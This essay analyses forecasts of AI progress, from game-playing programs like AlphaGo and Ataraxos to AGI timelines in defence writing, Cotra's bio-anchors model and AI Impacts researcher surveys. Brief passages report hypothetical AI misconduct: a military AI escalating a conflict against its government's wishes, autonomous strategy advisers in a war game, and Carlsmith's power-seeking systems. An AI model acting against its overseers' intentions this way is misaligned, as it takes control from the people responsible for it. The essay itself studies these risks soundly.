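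DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, 4–1 in March 2016, two years after a forecast that it would take a decade for a machine to win.

The programs behind Bostrom's trend all judged a move by playing out thousands of partly random games from it and counting the wins, a method called Monte Carlo tree search. AlphaGo kept the search but added neural networks, trained on expert games and self-play, to suggest moves and estimate who was winning. DeepMind also ran it on far more hardware than hobbyists and academics could afford. In tests before the Lee match, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs. By the Elo formula, that score corresponds to a lead of nearly 1,100 points, an improvement that chess programs took about twenty years to make.

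Armstrong and Sotala's distinction between grind and insight fits the two games well. Extrapolating a trend in ratings assumes that the usual mix of small improvements and faster computers will continue, and in chess that mix was enough. In Go, a new method arrived together with a large budget, and the earlier ratings reflected neither. The Go trend also rested on only a few years of data from one family of programs, which could show how fast that family was improving but not how often a better family comes along.

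For both Hut's guess and the trend forecast of 2014, the true wait was about a fifth of the predicted one. Hut expected 100 years and it took 19, while Bostrom and Coulom expected ten and it took two. The 2014 forecast was off by 8 years instead of 81, but it was made much closer to the event.

### Poker and Diplomacy

Chess and Go players can see the whole board, but poker players can't see each other's cards and have to bluff. The program Libratus beat leading professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in 2017, and Pluribus did so at six-player tables in 2019. A hold'em player has one of only 1,326 possible two-card hands, so a program can consider every hand an opponent might hold. That becomes impossible in games with much more hidden information.

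In Diplomacy, seven players fight for control of a map of Europe. They negotiate privately before each turn, then reveal their moves at the same time, and they can break their promises. A player who can't win allies will lose, however well they place their armies, so the game is more like the dock strike than chess or poker is.

Meta's program Cicero (2022) used a language model to write messages and a planning system to predict what the other players would do and choose its own moves. It played 40 games against 82 people in an anonymous online league. Its average score was more than double theirs, and it ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game.

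Gizmodo's *DeepMind’s New AI Uses Game Theory to Trounce Humans in ‘Stratego’* listed Diplomacy that December among the games at which AI could beat people. That is true of the people Cicero played, but they were members of an online league, not the world's best players. Each round of negotiation lasted five minutes, which left less time to build trust than longer games allow. Cicero's result therefore differs in kind from Deep Blue's or AlphaGo's, and Diplomacy has no well-known dated forecast to compare it with.

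### Stratego

Stratego is a board wargame in which each side has 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. Players cannot see what an opposing piece is until it attacks or is attacked. Each player can choose from more than 10³³ starting arrangements. Google DeepMind (2022) explained that poker methods fail in Stratego because a game often lasts hundreds of moves, and it is hard to see how any one move affects the result.

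The owner of Gravon, an online platform for Stratego, recalls in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that many players thought no AI would ever give people real competition, let alone reach the top ten. DeepMind's program DeepNash did both. It learned by playing itself and did not search ahead during games. According to the paper, it won 97.1% of 800 games against the strongest existing programs and 84% of its games against Gravon's human experts, and ranked third on the platform in April 2022.

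DeepNash was still not the best player in the world. Vincent de Boer, a former world champion who had played it, expected only that it would do "very well" in the World Championship. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Stratego as a game on which developers had spent millions of dollars without matching the top humans.

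Ataraxos, a Stratego program built by researchers at Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University and Stanford, played Pim Niemeijer in July 2025, more than a year before *Nature* published the work on 30 September 2026. Niemeijer was a four-time world champion who had spent over 600 weeks at the top of the rankings. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1, according to AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, the team's archive of the match. If draws count half, it scored 85%, which by the Elo formula is a lead of about 300 points, roughly the gap in chess between a grandmaster and a master. Top human players seldom win by such a margin, because attacking in Stratego means taking risks with unknown pieces.

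Actu Alt Plus' *Stratego, l’IA Ataraxos bat le champion pour 8 000 dollars* (2026) adds that the program won 38 of 40 demonstration games at the world championship that August. Training it on 16 graphics cards had cost less than $8,000.

Ataraxos learned entirely from games against itself. During a game, it keeps estimating what each hidden piece is likely to be from what the opponent has done so far. Before it moves, it looks ahead from arrangements that fit those estimates and briefly trains on the current position to adjust the general strategy it learned beforehand. Bluffing makes the game difficult because each bluff is worth less the more often a player bluffs, as one of the researchers explains in Zewe's *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* (2026). A program therefore can't judge a move from the current position alone, because the move's value also depends on how often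 the program would do the same thing with other pieces.

As with Stratego, training a program for Generals.io, a real-time war game with hidden territory, cost little. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program trained in seven days on four graphics cards. It beat the two strongest human players by 189–67 and 32–18, and came first in every weekly ranking for two months.

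### How the forecasts compare

| Game | Forecast | Basis | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Simon and Newell, 1957: champion within ten years | Intuition | May 1997 | 30 years too early |
| Chess | Levy, 1968: no program beats him by 1978 | Intuition | First lost in December 1989 | None |
| Chess | Straight line as of 1983, drawn in hindsight: 1994 | Measured trend | May 1997 | 3 years too early |
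| Chess | Kurzweil, 1990: champion by 1998 | Measured trend | May 1997 | None |
| Go | Hut, 1997: a hundred years or more | Intuition | March 2016 | At least 81 years too late |
| Go | Bostrom, 2014: about a decade | Measured trend | March 2016 | About 8 years too late |
| Go | Coulom, 2014: perhaps ten years | Intuition | March 2016 | About 8 years too late |
| Stratego | Many players, before 2022: no AI in the top ten, ever | Intuition | April 2022 | No date to measure from |

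In chess, forecasts based on trends did better than those based on intuition. In Go the two tied, since in 2014 extrapolating the trend gave the same answer as the specialist. Levy's success shows that intuition can work when the forecaster knows the task well and asks a narrow question about the near future. The sample is small, and Simon and Hut are in it partly because their failures are famous.

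Simon and Newell expected machines to win sooner than they did, while everyone in the table who gave a date for Go expected it to take longer than it did. Adding decades to every AI forecast because of the failures of the 1960s would have made the Go forecasts less accurate.

None of these people gave a range or a probability, although Hut's "or even longer" and Coulom's reluctance suggest that they were unsure. A bare "ten years" leaves out how likely the forecaster thought an earlier result was. It would have been useful, for example, if a forecaster in 2014 had given a result like AlphaGo's a 10% chance by 2016.

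### From a game to open-ended strategy

Beating the best Stratego player takes planning, bluffing and drawing conclusions from an opponent's behaviour, and machines now do all three better than people in that game. This shows that machines can, in principle, handle hidden information and deception. Zewe suggests that the same methods could help with business negotiations, cybersecurity and military manoeuvres.

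Someone would first have to turn the negotiation into a game. Ataraxos could practise against itself because the rules of Stratego specify every legal move and who has won, but the dock strike has no such rules.

Stratego, chess and Go also have two sides, and one side's gain is the other's loss. Any finite game of this kind has a strategy that, on average, no opponent can beat, even one who knows it. A program that gets close to that strategy can do well without understanding its opponent. Ataraxos played one fixed strategy throughout its match, and Niemeijer, who knew this, had twenty games in which to look for a weakness. De Boer considered that a large handicap for the machine, so its result is good evidence that people can't easily exploit it. In a strike, both sides can lose, and a third party can change the outcome by switching its support. No strategy there has the same guarantee,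 and understanding the other people matters much more.

Even in two-player games, a program may be further from the unbeatable strategy than its results suggest. The amateur's win over KataGo was not a fluke. Ars Technica's *Figuring out why AIs get flummoxed by some games* (2026) describes Go positions that relative beginners could handle but that defeat strong programs.

Most of the champion programs also play only one game. General-purpose language models can attempt any game whose rules someone writes down. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve of them on 50 newly generated betting games with hidden cards. The games were new, so the models could not have memorised the answers. On 27 games for which the researchers could calculate perfect play, the leading models did as well as a perfect player would expect to. A model's ranking also predicted its results in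 six other new games, including a market and a negotiation, better than a ranking of general ability did.

This is some evidence for a strategic skill that carries over between games. Wins by Deep Blue or Ataraxos could not provide such evidence. But the models played only each other, and they had no memory between deals, so they could not build a reputation or learn an opponent's habits. Shadarevian and colleagues also found that reasoning about the opponent did not yet improve the models' results. Tests such as Colonel Blotto, in which players divide troops between battlefields, and simulated international crises require more of this reasoning.

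People forecasting when machines will outthink human strategists also lack ratings like those that made computers' progress at chess predictable. Elo ratings work because chess players meet often, under the same rules, and every game ends in a result both sides accept. Rating union negotiators the same way would require dozens of comparable strikes for each negotiator, against opponents who had also faced one another. A machine would have to take part in many more strikes before anyone could extrapolate a trend from its ratings.

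## Forecasts from 2015 to 2022 that put strategic general AI decades away

While programs were winning at Go and poker, several writers on war and government distinguished sharply between playing a game and making strategy. They expected specialised programs to change warfare soon, but thought that general AI, which real strategy seemed to require, was far off. Some gave no date, and the dates that others gave came from surveys or individual opinion.

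### Where the dates came from

Kareem Ayoub, a medical and doctoral student at Oxford who also researched AI, and Kenneth Payne, a political psychologist at King's College London, published "Strategy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence" online in 2015. They expected narrow AI, meaning programs optimised for one kind of environment, to have a profound effect on strategy "in the very near future". They called general AI a "more distant prospect", a phrase that gives no date. They also noted that a program had solved a simple form of two-player poker, but that the best people could still win at a less restricted form. The program Libratus ended that human lead in 2017.

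Payne (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence*, an article for the journal *Survival*, compared AI with nuclear weapons. He called AGI a "spectre, albeit distant" and expected narrow programs to outperform more general ones in their own fields "for a long while to come", again without naming a year. He contrasted Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, who warned of great peril, with the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, who contended that AI had made only faltering advances towards AGI. He gave no reference for either view. His main conclusion, that adaptable AI would change strategy more than nuclear weapons had, didn't depend on a date.

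In a 2021 interview with the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute, Payne put AGI "a very long way" off and expected people to keep a role in strategic decisions for the rest of his life. He added that his scepticism might reflect his "own inclination", because he had spent much more time thinking about human minds than about AI. An expert on how people make war may not be able to judge how soon machines will do it better, which is an example of what Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise.

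The most official forecast came from the White House in October 2016. The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) describes a consensus among private-sector experts, shared by the council's technology committee, that general AI "will not be achieved for at least decades". In a covering letter, President Obama's science adviser, John Holdren, and his chief technology officer, Megan Smith, called it "very unlikely" that machines would match or exceed people's broad intelligence in the next 20 years.

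The footnote to the consensus gives a range of expert opinion from 2030 to centuries away, without citing a source. Since 2030 was only 14 years off, the experts can't all have shared the consensus. Elsewhere the council cites a survey by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, reported in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. The median answers were a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2022 and a 50% chance by 2040. A straight line between them reaches about 41% in 2036, when the letter's 20 years run out. The same method gives 28% for the most cautious of the four groups surveyed. Few people would call either figure "very unlikely". Holdren and Smith may have had better reasons than those in print, but the survey cited in their own report supports a less confident statement.

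The letter's 20 years run until October 2036, but its reasoning can be examined now.

### The argument for "decades"

None of these works sets out the whole argument in steps, but together they support this one:

1. Beating human strategists takes general understanding.
2. General understanding takes breakthroughs that are not yet in sight.
3. Experts expect those breakthroughs around the middle of the century.
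4. So machines will not outthink human strategists for decades.

### Does strategy need general understanding?

Payne says it does, because he sees strategy as psychology. A strategist must judge what opponents want, how hard they will fight for it and what they think of the strategist's own resolve. People often don't know how badly they want something until the fighting starts, and wounded prestige can make them want it more. In the 1950s and 1960s, some American theorists tried to reduce nuclear strategy to calculation. But in Payne's reading of the Cuban missile crisis, the people in charge were confused and afraid, felt their way forward, and did not act much like players in a mathematical game.

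In the dock strike, too, a union that would have settled for a small raise in the first week may refuse a large one in the fifth because the operator has insulted its members. Payne doubts that a machine without a body, a social life or evolved emotions can easily follow such changes, because these things give human decisions so much of their meaning.

Much of the trouble he describes, however, concerns whether a machine would serve its owners rather than whether it could beat their opponents. A military AI might misread its government's wishes and escalate a conflict that the government wanted to contain, but it could still outplay the other side. His objection still has some force, because somebody has to decide what counts as winning in an open-ended contest, and a strategist who achieves the wrong goal hasn't done the job.

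A machine may also be able to predict anger or pride without feeling either. Payne himself expected AI advisers to find an enemy's weaknesses and to be free of groupthink, excessive optimism and other failings of human committees. Cicero, which could do almost nothing but play Diplomacy, offers some evidence that general understanding isn't necessary. But it succeeded against online players in short rounds of talks, so we don't know how such a specialist would do against professional negotiators over several months.

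Payne's 2021 list of what machines find hard, which included working out what an opponent intends, also became outdated quickly. The summary of his essay three years later, Payne (2024), in *Kenneth Payne asks*, referred to AI "capable of deducing human intentions", and in 2026 he tested language models' strategic behaviour himself. Even if strategy needs broad understanding, a machine might acquire that understanding without first becoming AGI in every other respect.

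### Breakthroughs that were not in sight

In 2016 the National Science and Technology Council called the gap between narrow and general AI a "broad chasm" and noted that decades of attempts to extend narrow programs into general ones had met with little success. Every application seemed to need its own methods, so a program that played Go was no help with translation. Two years later, Payne still found AI "narrow and brittle", unable to use memory and imagination flexibly in an unfamiliar situation or to settle for a reasonable compromise between conflicting goals. He also mentioned the difficulty of "conceptualising and coding AGI", which suggests that researchers would have to work out what general intelligence is before building it.

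Researchers have since built much more general systems without working that out. They trained large language models to predict text, and found that one model could translate, write programs and answer questions about law. The council had asked researchers what signs would show that general AI was getting closer. One was a single method that could do work that had previously required several. Another was transfer learning, in which a program trained to translate English into Spanish could then learn much more quickly to translate Chinese into French or write Russian poetry. Language models have since shown both signs. Researchers also suggested looking for success at broader, less structured tasks, such as housecleaning by a robot. This last sign is the most relevant to strategy, because a problem like the dock strike has very little structure.

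People who can't see how a problem will be solved have good reason to be unsure when it will be solved, including whether it will take long. In 2014, most Go programmers couldn't foresee AlphaGo's method, which was two years away. Language models may have been the missing breakthrough, and it may be true that nobody could see them coming in 2016. That would support the premise that the breakthrough was not in sight, but it weakens the inference from "not in sight" to "decades away".

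### What experts' dates can support

Using the median of a large survey is a reasonable way to reduce the influence of the enthusiasts who publish predictions, and Michie's 1972 poll shows that a group of computer scientists can forecast fairly well. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median dates for a 50% chance ranged from 2040 to 2050 across the four groups. "Around mid-century" is a fair, if slightly late, summary of those dates.

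But to say "not for decades" is to treat the median forecast as the earliest likely date. The surveys of the period also didn't give very stable answers. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) pointed out that researchers surveyed in 2017 gave much later dates when asked about automating all labour than when asked about machines doing every task, and he advised against putting much weight on the numbers.

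The council expressed doubts about long-range forecasts, citing a review which found that technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips. It also said that most of the dated predictions in Armstrong and colleagues' collection had put general AI "in the next 20 years", though only about a third fell near that mark. A poor long-range record is a reason to distrust late dates as well as early ones. The council's report also notes that the error rate on an image-recognition test fell from 26% in 2011 to 3.5% in 2015, a pace that surprised AI experts.

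The argument needs all three premises. If each is 80% likely to be true and they are independent, the chance that all three hold is 0.8³, or about 51%. Machines might still take decades for some other reason, but this argument alone would justify much less confidence than "very unlikely" suggests.

### Biological anchors: a calculation that gave the 2050s

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, published a forecast of when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. She assumed that existing methods would eventually produce it if developers could afford enough computation. Even on that assumption, her forecast centred on the 2050s.

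Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, explains the method. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, had taken about 10²³ arithmetic operations. Cotra estimated how quickly developers could increase spending on computing, how quickly its price would fall and how quickly better algorithms would get more out of each operation. Multiplying the three rates gives the growth of "effective compute".

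She then had to estimate how much computation transformative AI would take. Nobody had measured this, so she chose several guesses, called anchors, and gave each a weight. Some were based on the computing capacity of the human brain, and another on all the computation that animal brains had performed during evolution. The guesses based on the human brain depended on whether an AI would have to learn to plan over seconds, weeks or years.

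If effective compute grows by a constant factor *g* each year, and the threshold is *T* times the largest training run so far, the wait in years is log *T* / log *g*. Alexander describes the gap in Cotra's model as about twelve orders of magnitude, which makes *T* about a trillion. He gives the annual growth factor as 3.6 in her model and 10.7 in later measurements by the research group Epoch. The table applies the formula to both growth factors, starting in 2020, and includes thresholds a thousand times lower and higher. The resulting dates are not Cotra's own, because her model weighted many thresholds and did not hold growth constant.

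| Threshold, compared with GPT-3 | Date if growth is 3.6-fold a year | Date if growth is 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| A billion times | 2036 | 2029 |
| A trillion times | 2042 | 2032 |
| A thousand trillion times | 2047 | 2035 |

At the slower rate, choosing the highest threshold instead of the lowest moves the date by 11 years, and the forecaster has no measurement to settle the choice. So the forecast still depends heavily on judgement, although the arithmetic is exact. A forecast of strategic superiority would depend on it even more. The consequences of a bad settlement in the dock strike take four years to appear, which might be a reason to use the threshold based on planning over years. Alexander argues that long projects usually break down into shorter tasks, since staff at AI companies join and leave while the work continues. That seems right for much of software but is less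 clear for bargaining, where a promise made in the first month can limit every later move.

The model's main error, however, was in how fast algorithms improve. Cotra assumed about 30% a year, and the later estimate was 200%. The thresholds seem to have caused less of the error. According to Astral Codex Ten, the extreme guesses largely cancel out, and using only the threshold based on the human brain, with a planning horizon of hours to days, hardly changes the result.

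Cotra started from researchers' finding that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, halved about every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. She lowered this rate because, she reasoned, researchers could work directly on a narrow test like this one, whereas transformative AI might require progress on several problems at once. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy. The measured rate was therefore too slow for frontier AI, and Cotra's adjustment lowered it further. She had warned readers that this was the part of the model she had "spent the least time thinking about".

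Cotra moved her own median to 2040 in 2022. In 2023, Tom Davidson added AI's contribution to AI research to her model, which moved its median from 2053 to 2043. When John Crox put newer measurements into Davidson's version in 2025, it gave 2030. Cotra's original model had given less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those Alexander now regards as the current median forecasts. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research thought the model was overconfident because it used single values rather than ranges for inputs such as the pace of algorithmic improvement.

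Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, expected the whole method to fail. He doubted the anchors and thought some new approach would make the calculation irrelevant. He also argued that the 2050s were too late, because if existing methods were going to take that long, researchers would probably find better ones first. Alexander thinks Yudkowsky was right that the forecast was too late, although progress has come from existing methods rather than a new approach. AGI has not yet arrived, so this judgment is provisional and the thresholds remain untested.

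Cotra now works at METR, and her more recent revisions go in the same direction. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she reported in March that the forecasts she had made for the year in January already looked "much too conservative" for software engineering. She gave a 10% chance that, by the end of 2026, AI companies would automate their research so fully that losing all their human technical staff would slow progress by only 25%. She thought this much more likely within three or five years. She wrote that she no longer saw a solid trend that would rule it out for the near future.

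### Carlsmith's 65% by 2070

Joseph Carlsmith, also at Open Philanthropy, came closer than Cotra to forecasting a machine strategist. In April 2021 he gave a probability of about 65% that it would be possible and affordable by 2070 to build systems he called APS. These systems have advanced capabilities, meaning they outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power, such as science, hacking, persuasion, or business, military and political strategy. They also plan, using a model of the world to pursue objectives, and have strategic awareness, meaning their models represent what would follow from gaining or losing power over people and the world.

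AlphaGo plans in this sense, but its model covers only the Go board, so it lacks strategic awareness. A system with that awareness could answer a question such as "What would happen if I had more computing power?" about as well as a person, and would use the answer in its plans.

An APS system need not have strategic superiority, because strategy is only one of the tasks on Carlsmith's list. A system might qualify through science and hacking while bargaining badly, though one that beat every human negotiator would probably qualify too. Carlsmith deliberately made the definition less demanding than AGI to include any system whose pursuit of power would be worth worrying about.

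Carlsmith gave the 65% with little analysis, saying he wouldn't spend much time on the question. He cited Cotra's model, which gave transformative AI a more than 65% chance of arriving by 2070; the 2017 survey; and Metaculus, a public forecasting site whose median date for the first AGI was 2038. His figure therefore rests partly on Cotra's thresholds and partly on other people's opinions. He could imagine going somewhat lower, but thought that anything under 10% would be "weirdly confident".

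Carlsmith gave a 65% probability by 2070 but did not specify how it was spread over the 49 years. If the chance were the same each year, it would be about 2.1%, which leaves a 35% chance that the event has not happened by 2070 (0.979⁴⁹ ≈ 0.35). The median would then fall in 2053, with a 27% chance by 2036. The 65% covers the whole period, so reading it as "around 2070" is a mistake. Carlsmith chose 2070 as a year that many of his readers would live to see.

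In May 2022 he raised his estimate of the risk that such systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 from about 5% to more than 10%. The estimate combines the 65% with five other judgements, and he didn't say in his note which of them had changed.

### Defence writing in 2026

Defence publications now carry much earlier dates. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026), an article for the American news site Defense One, reported in November that experts thought superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". They reasoned that AI was already speeding up research and might create a runaway loop. The headline is no easier to score than "very unlikely" was in 2016, because "may" could mean 5% or 50%.

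In *Forecasting Factors That Will Either Hinder Or Accelerate AI Progress* (Defence Horizon Journal), Gettel (2026) wrote that many experts expect the technology by the end of the decade, but that the timing of its widespread use is debatable. LEAP's median forecast is later, at 2050.

Gettel's distinction between arrival and use matters for strategy because generals could refuse to hand over decisions that a machine would make better. Payne noted in 2018 that armed forces had kept their cavalry, and later their piloted aircraft, partly out of tradition. Fear of a rival could instead push generals to hand decisions over. In the Carnegie Council interview, Payne recalled a RAND war game in which players had to imagine that both sides had autonomous systems advising on strategy. Neither side knew how much the other had left to its machines. As he remembered it, each assumed that the enemy's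 system was more autonomous and hurried to escalate first.

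## Surveys asking AI researchers for a date

The White House's science council and Carlsmith relied partly on surveys of AI researchers. These surveys reach people who would never publish a date themselves, but the answers are mostly expert intuition. The best-known survey takes about 15 minutes and asks for several forecasts, so respondents have little time to calculate anything.

### Who answers

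In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom surveyed people from two conferences, members of a Greek AI association and some of the field's most cited authors. They asked when a machine would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and got 170 replies. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* reports median answers of an even chance by 2040 to 2050 and a nine in ten chance by 2075. One of the conferences was about AGI, so part of the sample had already shown an interest in it.

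AI Impacts has run a larger series since 2016, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. It asks about HLMI, which demands much more because machines must outdo human workers at every task, so an answer of 2045 means something different in the two projects. AI Impacts tells respondents to ignore tasks in which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider whether machines could do the work, regardless of whether anyone would use them. HLMI would not be delayed if dockworkers refused on principle to bargain with a machine, but it would be delayed if machines bargained worse than people. The probability that machines surpass human strategists by a given date is therefore at least as high as the forecast probability of HLMI by that date, and the same holds for forecasts of superintelligence.

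For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts wrote individually to about 20,000 researchers, everyone it could reach who had published in the previous year at any of six leading conferences and journals. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and AI Impacts paid people to respond. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 people. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods gives the response rate as 15% and cites an analysis suggesting that a mailing list this long usually gets about 10%.

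Because 85% of the field didn't reply, the people who did could differ from those who didn't. AI Impacts looked up details of many who hadn't replied and found some differences. Women answered about two-thirds as often as the average, but they made up only about a tenth of the population. People who had been undergraduates in Asia answered 84% as often as the average. Those who did answer expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the other respondents, so more replies from this group would have made the combined date somewhat earlier. Enthusiasts didn't dominate the replies, since only about 10% of respondents reported a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

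So the sample probably fairly represents the views of published AI researchers. It is less clear that they have any skill at this kind of forecast. Half had worked in their area of AI for five years or less, and the milestones they were forecasting were often decades away. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents, though experts in AI research, might lack general forecasting skill.

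### Two ways of asking the same question

AI Impacts randomly assigns half its respondents to estimate the probability that HLMI will arrive within a given number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. The other half estimate how many years it will take for that probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Someone with settled beliefs who gives HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years should answer "50%" when asked about 20 years and "20 years" when asked about 50%.

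In the 2023 survey, researchers who were given a probability and asked for a year put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 17 years away, in about 2040. Those who were given a year and asked for a probability put it 34 years away, in about 2057. The second wording had also produced later dates in earlier surveys. One possible reason is that mentioning 50 years in the question makes such a long wait seem reasonable, but Grace and colleagues don't know which wording gives the more accurate forecast. They fit a curve to each person's three answers and average the curves, giving the two wordings equal weight. They publish the year in which the average reaches 50%.

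| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI by | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 years |

The date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then came 13 years closer in little more than a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. The second shift happened because researchers changed their minds. AI Impacts had also widened the survey from two conferences to six venues, but this had no notable effect on the answers. The wording of the question can't explain the shift either, because even the longer of the 2023 answers to its two wordings, 34 years, was shorter than the combined answer of 2022.

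Forecasts for particular tasks changed much less than those for HLMI. Both surveys asked about the same 32 tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, and on average the expected dates moved only one year earlier. Twenty-one moved earlier and eleven later. The two results don't strictly conflict, because HLMI depends on the hardest tasks, which may not be on the list. But they suggest that respondents had formed a new overall impression of AI and hadn't derived their HLMI dates from forecasts for individual tasks.

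The larger sample in 2023 gave a more precise estimate of the average opinion, but individual forecasts for HLMI still varied widely. Even so, when AI Impacts asked respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date, only 10% answered "a lot".

### The same event, 69 years later

AI Impacts asked other respondents about full automation of labour (FAOL), which covers every occupation, while HLMI covers every task. Both questions came with the same instructions about juries and about judging feasibility rather than adoption.

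The 2023 respondents gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving by 2047 and full automation of labor (FAOL) a 50% chance by 2116. The two dates should be the same or very close, because occupations are made up of tasks, and machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can presumably do every occupation.

The two median dates, 2047 and 2116, are 69 years apart, down from 104 years in 2022. The FAOL answers gave a 10% chance by 2037 and 50% by 2116, and a straight line between those points reaches about 15% in 2047. The other question produced 50% for that year, though both seem to describe the same event. Whenever the event happens, at least one of the median dates will be off by more than 34 years.

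AI Impacts put the two questions to different people, so no individual had to contradict themselves to produce this result. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi asked whether researchers really expect AI that can do everything better than people to sit more or less unused for several generations. Perhaps none of them do, since no one answered both questions. But random assignment should have produced two groups with much the same beliefs, so the gap has to come from the questions.

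A forecaster who works from a calculation, as Cotra did, has to pick a threshold, and would get the same date for "tasks" and "occupations" if the two descriptions mean the same thing, though that date might still be badly wrong. The researchers seem instead to have responded to whatever each phrase brought to mind. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in 2016 the median answers for FAOL were 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for 50% and 200 years for 90%. Each number is double the one before, which looks more like a rough sense of "a very long time" than the result of a calculation.

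Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possible explanations. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so those asked about FAOL may have allowed for a war or some other disaster. But to lower the probability from 50% to 15%, they would have had to see about a 70% chance of a disruption before 2047 bad enough to stop AI from reaching that level. Few AI researchers are likely to think this.

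People may also think of physical work when they hear "occupation" and of computer work when they hear "task". This could explain part of the gap, but respondents to the same survey gave a 50% chance of a machine installing the wiring in a new home within 17 years. They didn't generally expect skilled manual work to remain beyond machines' abilities until the next century.

The order of the questions may matter more. Before estimating a date for FAOL, respondents had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then name an existing job that would be among the last to go. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date. If so, the FAOL answer may be the more carefully considered one, since HLMI also requires machines to do the hardest tasks, and respondents asked about HLMI weren't prompted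 to think about them. Or the exercise may simply have put difficulties in people's minds. We can't tell from the survey which explanation is right.

Respondents may also have estimated when AI would be adopted, despite being told to think about feasibility instead. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, provides some indirect support for this. It describes the FAOL estimate as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment". If specialists writing a review can misread the question that way, so can a researcher hurrying through a questionnaire. Adoption could easily come decades after feasibility, especially in jobs where law or custom requires a person.

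One way to handle the gap is to treat both questions as imperfect measurements of the same belief. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, pooled the answers and got a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This 55-year range reflects what the respondents told AI Impacts more fairly than the single date of 2047.

AI Impacts also defends asking for guesses at all. It argues that governments are betting on the future when they decide whether to hurry or restrain a technology, and that without a trustworthy model, the guesses of many informed people are often better than the decision-maker's unstated guess. It adds that the numbers are rough estimates and that people should often respond to them with further analysis rather than act on the exact figures. This is a good defence of using the surveys to find out whether researchers rule out an early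 date. In 2023 they didn't, giving HLMI a 10% chance by 2027. The defence is weaker when 2047 is quoted as the date when researchers expect human-level AI.

### How the surveys' milestones have fared

Shorter-range questions give a better test. In 2023, respondents dated 39 tasks, with about 250 people answering for each. AI Impacts told them to call a task feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could get AI to do it in less than a year, should it choose to try. They expected most of the tasks to be feasible within ten years. The six exceptions were these:

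| Task | Median wait | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Replicate a high-quality machine-learning paper | 12 years | 2035 |
| Work out the equations governing a virtual world after spending time in it | 12 years | 2035 |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new home | 17 years | 2040 |
| Research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper | 19 years | 2042 |
| Prove theorems fit for today's top mathematics journals | 22 years | 2045 |
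| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | 27 years | 2050 |

The survey's example of a long-standing problem was a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. Respondents expected machines to solve such a problem three years after reaching HLMI, which by definition covers every task. The two answers could both be right, because people haven't solved most of these problems either, and a machine could be better than every mathematician and still fail to solve them. But the answers are another sign that respondents estimated the date for HLMI separately from the dates for individual tasks.

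AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums them up as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". But the median forecast for famous mathematical problems was about 2054, roughly four years later than in 2023, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

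The month the survey came out, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by AI, to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The survey's forecast was about 28 years too late, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to predict this, in July 2025. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

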